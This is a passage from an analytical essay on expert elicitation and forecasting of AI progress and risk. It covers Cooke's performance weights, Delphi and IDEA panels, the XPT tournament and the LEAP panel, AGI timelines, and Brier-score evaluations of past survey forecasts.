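The measure of success was still calibration times information, and performance weights scored higher because they gave more information. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but Colson and Cooke found that they gave about twice as much information, which means ranges roughly half as wide. This is a good trade-off for someone who needs a precise estimate, though someone planning for the worst case might prefer equal weights.

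Some evidence doesn't use Cooke's measure. Colson and Cooke describe an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. The analysis produced that many predictions by dividing the same questions in every possible way, and the underlying data come from only 62 studies.

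Cooke and colleagues also found that the simplest approach, an equal average of the experts' medians, had errors 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted distribution. Going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction in error, though they call it 65%. Most of that reduction doesn't require any test questions, because averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights cuts the error by about 32%. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about 12%, and even that may overstate their benefit, since they seem to have been tested on the same questions used to set them.

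One example shows why full distributions help. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40.

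Cooke argues that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts should get the same weight, and the combined forecast should be 50%. If the test leaves out a toss that landed tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the omitted toss only a 32% chance of tails. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much it affected Clemen's results.

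Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck, which would make weighting them pointless. They randomly swapped the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the shuffled panels' 95th percentile in two or three of the 49 studies. It was above it in 20. Very low scores were especially hard to reproduce by shuffling, so the best-supported use of test questions may be to identify the worst experts rather than the best.

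Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the main studies in its favour, but the data are public.

### Discussion and group pressure

There is less evidence about discussion and revision. According to the health-care guidance, recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical support. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, gives its main finding in the title. Experts are usually overconfident, so greater uncertainty is probably an improvement. Greater consistency could be good or bad, because a group can agree on a wrong answer.

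A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each of $n$ experts makes errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their estimates has 61% of a single expert's error. If a discussion raises the correlation to 0.8 because everyone follows the most confident speaker, the average has 91% of a single expert's error. The discussion would have to reduce each expert's own error by about a third to make up for this. It might do so if several experts had misread the question, but probably not if they only heard opinions they already knew.

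To reduce pressure to conform, IDEA asks for private estimates before and after the discussion, and Delphi keeps answers anonymous. Neither removes the pressure entirely, since an expert who sees that everyone else said 10% may move towards 10% without learning anything.

The procedure can also influence the answers in other ways. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that the questionnaire made them choose "very low confidence" when they wanted to say "I don't know" or that a question was outside their expertise. The organisers also reported, as an advantage, that an opinion gets heard even if only one person holds it, whereas a consensus report may leave it out.

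### Cost and small panels

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that elicitation is not a cheap or easy substitute for research, and that people should use it only when the best available research still leaves too much uncertainty for a timely decision. Careful interviews and finding test questions both take time. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the effort usually goes into formulating clear questions, which any serious study must do anyway, and that online meetings have made interviews cheaper. They think the harder problem is finding analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it.

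Panels are small, with 4 to 21 experts in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. In *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, experts' opinions about conservation sites diverged so much that asking only a few could easily have given a biased estimate. But a larger panel isn't always much better. In the model above, with a correlation of 0.3, going from ten experts to a thousand only reduces the error from 61% to 55% of a single expert's. Having experts who don't all make the same mistake matters more, which supports Morgan's practice of including every school of thought.

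Performance weights shrink an already small panel, often giving all the weight to one person. Cooke says the experts with no weight haven't been rejected, because a smaller group already captures their input. But the choice of experts can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, leaving out three questions at a time gave weight to eight different experts. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to all of it, depending on which questions remained. Colson and Cooke's result supports the method on average, but it gives much weaker support for the one expert who gets all the weight in a given study.

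### Test questions about the distant future

A good test question resembles the real one and has an answer that organisers can check soon. Test questions about an ice sheet can meet both requirements, because specialists can estimate measurements that have been made but not yet published. The requirements conflict when the real question is about something that may happen in 2060. If the test questions are also about 2060, organisers can't calculate any weights until then.

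They could instead ask about obscure facts or about events in the next few months. Both would show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, and that habit may well carry over to longer forecasts. But an expert could be good at short-term forecasts and bad at long-term ones, or the reverse, because predicting next year can depend on knowing the current projects, while predicting several decades ahead depends more on judging which obstacles will turn out to be fundamental. The outcomes of short-term questions in a fast-moving field such as AI may also be correlated, since one new system can raise results on many benchmarks at once. Calleo calculates that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in the underlying model, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

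Cross-validation can't show whether skill on test questions carries over to the quantities researchers actually want to know, because it only uses some test questions to predict performance on others. The shuffling test has the same limitation. Colson and Cooke point out that these quantities are rarely observed, which is why people needed expert judgement.

Asking when something will happen is also difficult because some answers can be checked much sooner than others. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of an event by 2030 and another gives a 5% chance by 2070. If nothing has happened by 2031, the first expert's lowest range, up to 2030, has passed without the event, but the second expert's forecast can't be tested for decades unless the event comes early.

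Morgan raises the more basic concern that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He thinks experts are most likely to have predictive skill when the answer depends on empirical science and well-tested models, and less likely when it depends on how individuals and societies behave. The date of a technological milestone depends on both. A careful procedure can reduce misunderstandings and overconfidence, but it can't give experts predictive knowledge that none of them has.

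## Expert panels and tournaments on AI

Two large projects have used structured methods to forecast the future of AI: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. Several smaller studies use the Delphi method or the IDEA protocol to estimate particular risks.

### Four months of argument

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose forecasts come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. Forecasters also could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

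The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT with this problem in mind. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A contest for accuracy alone would give participants a motive to keep their best arguments to themselves.

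The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. If each had come to regard the other as equally well informed, both might have ended up near 1%.

They consider this puzzling if participants weighed the arguments impartially. It is less puzzling if people looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier to do when no result will embarrass them for decades. Nor did either group have a clearly better record on these subjects that might have persuaded the other to defer. (On 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*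 found the two groups about equally accurate overall.)

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One group was sceptical about AI risk and the other was concerned, and their forecasts of an existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart. The collaboration looked for evidence that might narrow the gap, and estimated that this evidence would narrow it by about one point in expectation.

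The groups were much closer when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The two groups may therefore disagree more about when serious harm would come than about whether it will. However, this question also covers a wider range of harms, so the longer period may not explain why the answers were closer.

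### Who joins LEAP

LEAP selects panellists for prominence because it aims to represent the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the organisers compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Invitees could also recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should make it harder for one school of thought to dominate the panel.

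| Group, as first listed | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel had 339 experts after three waves, so the other 59 presumably came through recommendations and other routes. The 7% participation rate is lower than in any round of ESPAI, but LEAP requires far more time. Its experts receive a survey every month, on which the median expert spends 44 minutes, while ESPAI is a single survey that takes about 15 minutes.

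People at the leading laboratories were especially likely to decline. They made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, or fewer than thirty people. People connected to effective altruism, a movement about using resources to do the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Many members of the movement work on risks from AI, and the organisers defined a connection broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

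To correct for this, the organisers use raking, which adjusts respondents' weights repeatedly until the panel matches the original list on age, employer and other characteristics. The weighted share of laboratory staff rises to 16% and that of effective altruists falls to 12%, but the main results hardly change. This suggests that the surplus of effective altruists did not distort the results much, since the panel had plenty of respondents both inside and outside that group. It is weaker evidence about the shortage of laboratory staff, because few of them answered and raking only counts each of them about twice. Some panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel may lose laboratory staff's answers on the topics they know best.

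LEAP found few differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. But only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP could easily have missed a large difference between their staff and everyone else.

Sixty of the 67 superforecasters invited and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions as the experts. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts that the organisers could compare, and more in 21%.

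The number of experts completing a survey also dropped by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, including 97 from think tanks and 57 from industry.

### Questions with an answer key

Each wave has five or six questions, with rules set in advance for what will count as an answer. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. For a quantity, panelists give the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

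A forecasting question's rules can exclude an event that many people would count. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

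Panelists also see background data, which saves them time but can anchor their forecasts. For the question about work hours, they saw that people used generative AI in 2% of American work hours. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version implied about 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which might have been higher if panelists had seen the later figure.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus a chance of prizes for accuracy. For probabilities, the organisers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is $p$ but reports $q$ should expect a penalty of

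$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The expected penalty is smallest when $q=p$, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 50% and reports 20% adds 0.09 to their expected penalty. But for very small probabilities, the incentive to report honestly almost disappears. Someone who believes 3% and reports 0.38%, the two XPT medians for extinction, adds less than 0.001. Even if someone could score such forecasts, a Brier prize would give people little reason to think hard about which number was right.

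If a question has no reliable data source, the organisers may ask panelists to estimate the true value when the date arrives. Other questions depend on how panelists will judge the state of the world, such as the disputed question about slow and rapid progress.

Panelists also write down their reasons, and the organisers give prizes for good ones. One expert thought that nothing since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while another called the progress since that release "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. More data on the last three years would probably not settle the disagreement, because both experts had seen the same progress. The organisers also turn free-text answers into new questions. In the first wave, panelists listed the main weaknesses of AI systems, and in the second they forecast how many of their colleagues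 would still consider each one serious in 2030.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide range of forecasts can mean that experts disagree or that each of them is unsure. Because LEAP asks for three values per person, the organisers can separate the two. If expert $i$'s forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of everyone's pooled forecast is

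$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is disagreement between them. Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The first term is 25 and the second is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total variance.

Across LEAP's questions of this type, 51% of the uncertainty came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. In the work-hours forecast for 2030, a quarter of experts gave a median of 9% or less and a quarter gave at least 30%. The typical expert's own range was similar, with a 25% chance of less than 9% and a 25% chance of more than 28%. So even if the experts all agreed on a best guess, about half of the uncertainty would remain.

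The organisers present the pooled forecast as a description of opinion rather than the best possible prediction. Pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce one that isn't well calibrated. This also applies to the averaged curves in ESPAI.

### AGI by 2050, on one condition

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Under the forecast's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panelists must also agree that such a system exists.

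In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it would, panelists then estimated when, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050. That date doesn't account for the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

For someone who holds all the median views, multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition.

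| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 with linear interpolation between the last two dates. This date is approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people. Saying that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result, since the same answers imply a less than 50% chance of AGI by then.

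ESPAI's 2024 date for HLMI was 2042, earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though HLMI is harder to achieve in that it includes physical tasks and must cost less than human workers. But LEAP's definition is stricter about commercial release and about outperforming the best professionals, and ESPAI told respondents to ignore major disruptions to science. The two groups also contain different kinds of experts. Given these differences, we can't conclude from the dates that LEAP's experts are more sceptical about the same technology.

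Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. On the more concrete question of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research organisation METR, the median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction risk in the XPT therefore don't imply scepticism about AI progress in general.

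LEAP can also show whether the same people change their minds, which is mostly impossible to tell by comparing ESPAI rounds. In Waves 1 and 8, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium". Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Surveying a new sample each time would have shown a small rise but hidden most of the movement in both directions.

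### The panel and the laboratory heads

The organisers of LEAP compared its 2025 forecasts with what the heads of leading AI companies had said in public in the preceding months.

| Public statement | Closest LEAP forecast |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025: AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | The average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match |
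| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term | The same |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | White-collar jobs grow by 2% by the end of 2030 (middle half of experts: −4% to 5%) |
| Elon Musk of xAI, August 2025: "about right" that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | The same |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, August 2025: AGI maybe in five to ten years | A conditional median of 2050, from the 2026 wave |

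The forecast of slight growth in white-collar employment conflicts with Musk's view under any definition, because white-collar employment would fall by 100% if AI replaced all jobs.

Amodei's warning about unemployment is easier to reconcile with the panel's forecast. He said what AI *could* do, so someone who gives that outcome a 20% chance can agree with him and still expect white-collar jobs to grow. Unemployment is also a different measure from the number of white-collar jobs, since it depends on jobs outside offices and on how many people are looking for work.

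The statements about AGI are harder to assess. Altman did not define the term in his. Hassabis described a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", which might come years before LEAP's AGI, a system that outperforms leading professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. His range ends in 2035, while the panel's 2026 answers imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's AGI by 2039. The different definitions probably explain part of this gap, but they could explain all of it only if the delay between the two kinds of AGI were quite long. Hassabis's range also doesn't fit the LEAP paper's summary, in which the lab leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

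The comparison also has a selection problem, because the paper picked notable statements by four people and compared them with the median of the whole panel. Some panelists presumably agree with Amodei, and the heads of AI companies have also made more cautious remarks. The simplest fix would be to give the four men LEAP's questions, including the definitions, and publish their answers beside the panel's.

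### Slow and rapid worlds

In a 2026 study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues asked how AI capabilities would develop, what would then happen to growth, productivity, employment and inequality, and which policies would be the best response. They used conditional questions, which ask what would happen if AI progress were slow, and again if it were rapid. Such questions distinguish people who expect modest economic growth because they think AI will improve slowly from those who think it will improve quickly but do little for the economy.

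LEAP did the same in Wave 9 (May and June 2026). In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Panelists forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| By | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
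|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than tenfold. Combining the columns into one overall probability would require the probability of each scenario, including a moderate one. The 23% for rapid progress is a predicted share of panelists, so it can't be used as the probability of that scenario.

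These figures aren't comparable with the XPT's 3% either, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity should be more likely than extinction. Experts also gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Someone can accept those estimates and still put the chance of extinction well below 1%.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, used the same scenarios to forecast possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. Economic growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with about 2% recently. Average global life satisfaction would barely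 change in either scenario.

The ten-year difference in life expectancy can't be read as the effect of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, which people use when they want to know about cause and effect. For example, a war that cut off the supply of computer chips would make slow progress more likely and could also shorten lives. Panelists who took this into account would give a lower life expectancy for the slow-progress scenario even if AI had no effect on health.

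### Turning benchmark scores into risks

AI developers can test whether a model solves a set of hacking exercises, but the results don't measure how much more damage criminals could do with it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to link such results to risk. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks gives a curve that can be used to convert a new model's score into a probability without another panel.

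The conversion assumes that the hardest exercise a model has solved is a good guide to how useful it would be in a real attack. If developers train a model specifically on such exercises, its score could rise without the model becoming more useful to criminals, and the old curve would then overstate the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the method to whole attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts, a convenience sample, made estimates in two rounds. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Choosing the range before stating confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. In Cooke's method, experts instead give a range for a fixed confidence of 90%.

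This is a lot of work. One model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, has ten factors, and each needs estimates for five levels of AI capability. That makes 50 sets of four numbers, with written reasons, before any revisions.

Errors can also build up. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and the panel's typical error on each is a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is a factor of about $e^{\sqrt{10}\,\ln 1.5}\approx3.6$. If all ten err in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx58$. Nine people from the same professional circle could well share a bias, so the panel's composition may matter more than the precision of its estimates.

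*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. They estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of risk would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

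Apart from a question about overall concern, experts only rated risks they said they knew about. This avoids uninformed guesses, but a different group rated each risk. If people tend to specialise in dangers they already consider serious, a risk rated mainly by specialists could rank above one rated mainly by generalists, even if the whole panel would have ranked them the other way round.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models can stand in for the experts on expert panels. It cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were more positive. Simulated panels might eventually produce useful risk estimates cheaply, but they can show what AI researchers expect only by imitating opinions already collected.

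### Accuracy without performance weights

These projects follow much of standard elicitation practice. They ask for numbers, and all but the broad Delphi study clearly collect written reasons. The XPT and the IDEA studies let people revise their answers after discussion. LEAP has no discussion round, though panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the results appear. Its experts answer online, without the long interviews Morgan recommends, in which an interviewer can notice a misunderstanding. LEAP's organisers had to drop a question about AI in school lessons after many panelists misread it.

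LEAP doesn't weight panelists' forecasts by their past accuracy, though accuracy does affect their prizes. It normally reports medians, citing research that a simple median does well in many settings. The weights it does apply correct for who joined the panel.

That could change, because LEAP's short-term questions are much like Cooke's test questions. Its three values divide outcomes into four ranges that should each contain the truth a quarter of the time, so the organisers could calculate a calibration score with $p_k=0.25$ for each range. These ranges would give less information about extreme outcomes than Cooke's, which include the outer 5% on each side. The organisers plan to study how short-term accuracy relates to long-run forecasts. If the most accurate panelists have different views about 2050 from the rest of the panel, readers will want to see their median as well.

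## How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody will be able to check a forecast like 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for years. But the same surveys and panels asked about nearer events, such as AI winning at poker or reaching a certain score on a test, and some of those forecasts have come due.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which LEAP uses for its accuracy prizes, averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome over a set of questions. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the 80% event happens. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, and the score is their average, about 0.14. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33.

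*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of the score. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 30% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance has perfect calibration but no resolution.

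To separate the two, sort the $N$ forecasts by stated probability. Suppose $n_k$ of them gave the probability $f_k$, and a share $o_k$ of those events happened. If $\bar o$ is the share of all events that happened, the Brier score is

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

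The base-rate term doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill, so scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster can score 0.05 by saying 5% every time.

A single event is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance and sees it happen gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect this on one in ten such forecasts. Suppose every event in a set really has a 50% chance, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 40%. The second forecaster scores better whenever an event doesn't happen, which is half the time. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 400 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Sets of AI forecasts are rarely that large, and the questions are rarely independent.

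### The 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the other version of the question asked about dates at least ten years after the survey, which had not yet arrived. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. So in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he judged which tasks had been feasible a year earlier, at five and a half years. He required a public demonstration, which he thinks makes his count conservative.

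Levermore rounded most median forecasts down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about. For instance, if respondents gave a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he treated their forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He rounded up forecasts below 10%.

| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Judged to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

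Ten of the 32 milestones had happened, and he estimated from the unrounded forecasts that respondents had expected about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which he called fairly good.

This verdict on the score seems generous. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the right figure. In the formula above, the base-rate term is 0.215, the calibration error is 0.018 and the resolution is 0.021. Almost three quarters of the resolution comes from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker. The rounding, however, makes respondents look worse than they were, because it turns a forecast of 45% into 10%.

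Levermore also tested whether respondents knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the real one. That shuffle was also worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the actual forecasts, so the comparison is only weak evidence that respondents could tell the fast areas from the slow ones.

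He also tested making every forecast 1.5 times later, which gave 0.27, and 1.5 times sooner, which gave 0.29. Applying his stated rounding rule to his published table gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead. The original forecasts still do better, but by less.

The score depends heavily on a few judgement calls. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the post, notes that Levermore changed his mind about two milestones after publication, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole difference comes from one of them, an AI that can explain its moves in a game. The other, beating the best players at the computer game Starcraft, had a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone has happened. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had happened, and the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34 depending on which ones they were.

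One debatable case is writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade, which he marked as not achieved three months after ChatGPT appeared.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Large errors in opposite directions like these can cancel out, leaving an average error near zero.

The score also covers only one of the survey's two question formats. The median respondent said ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song, but gave a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within ten years. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that asking for the chance within a fixed number of years gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

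The ten years ended in mid-2026. The median fixed-probabilities answers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by then, so a new scoring would be a much better test than one with only eight forecasts of 50% or more.

### Tasks from the 2023 survey

The 2023 respondents dated some harder tasks, and for most of these no one has run the exact test that the survey describes. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI systems, come close to some of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from a research institute that tracks AI, lists the best scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the mathematics olympiad result in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

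| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Related result | Why it doesn't settle the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model (train it further) so that it scores better on a benchmark | By 2028 | 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems where 1 matches human experts | RE-Bench includes fine-tuning but supplies starting code, and the score covers five of its seven problems |
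| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to existing software | Nobody has to build a whole site or secure its payments |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | By about 2035 | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | It is a contest for school pupils, and many entrants win gold |
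| Replicate a published machine learning study | By about 2035 | RE-Bench, as above | Its problems are tidy and give quick feedback |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | By about 2035 | Levermore judged it not yet feasible in February 2023 | It needs a timed comparison, and his judgement is old |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | After 2035 | 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Its answers are already known |

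Fine-tuning was almost certainly feasible by the end of 2025, and a simple payment site probably was too. Neither would show that respondents were wrong, because someone who gives a task a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028 might well have given it 30% by 2025, and events with a 30% chance happen often.

The Putnam is a better test of the forecasts because the 2016 survey asked about it too. Its median answers gave AI a 10% chance of success by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. AI's gold-medal performance at the olympiad in 2025 makes those dates look far too late, though the contests differ.

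Forecasts of when a task will be "feasible" are also easier to prove too late than too early. If an AI does the task in public before the forecast date, the forecast was too late. If the date passes and no AI has done the task, it may still be feasible because no laboratory may have tried it, so a forecast that was too early can go undetected for years.

Respondents may also not have known the current state of AI well. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in their survey, even those that AI might already have achieved. The October 2023 survey still included all ten milestones that Levermore thought AI had reached by that February, and the combined answers put the 50% date for each of them in the future. This is partly because the fitted curves can't assign any probability to the past. Respondents may also have set a higher standard than Levermore, or not have heard about the results.

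### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had known answers. These questions covered energy, weapons and disease as well as AI. Four of the AI results surprised both the superforecasters and the domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

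| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities for each outcome. But the same improvement in language models raised all these scores, so the evidence is closer to what one or two independent questions would provide than four.

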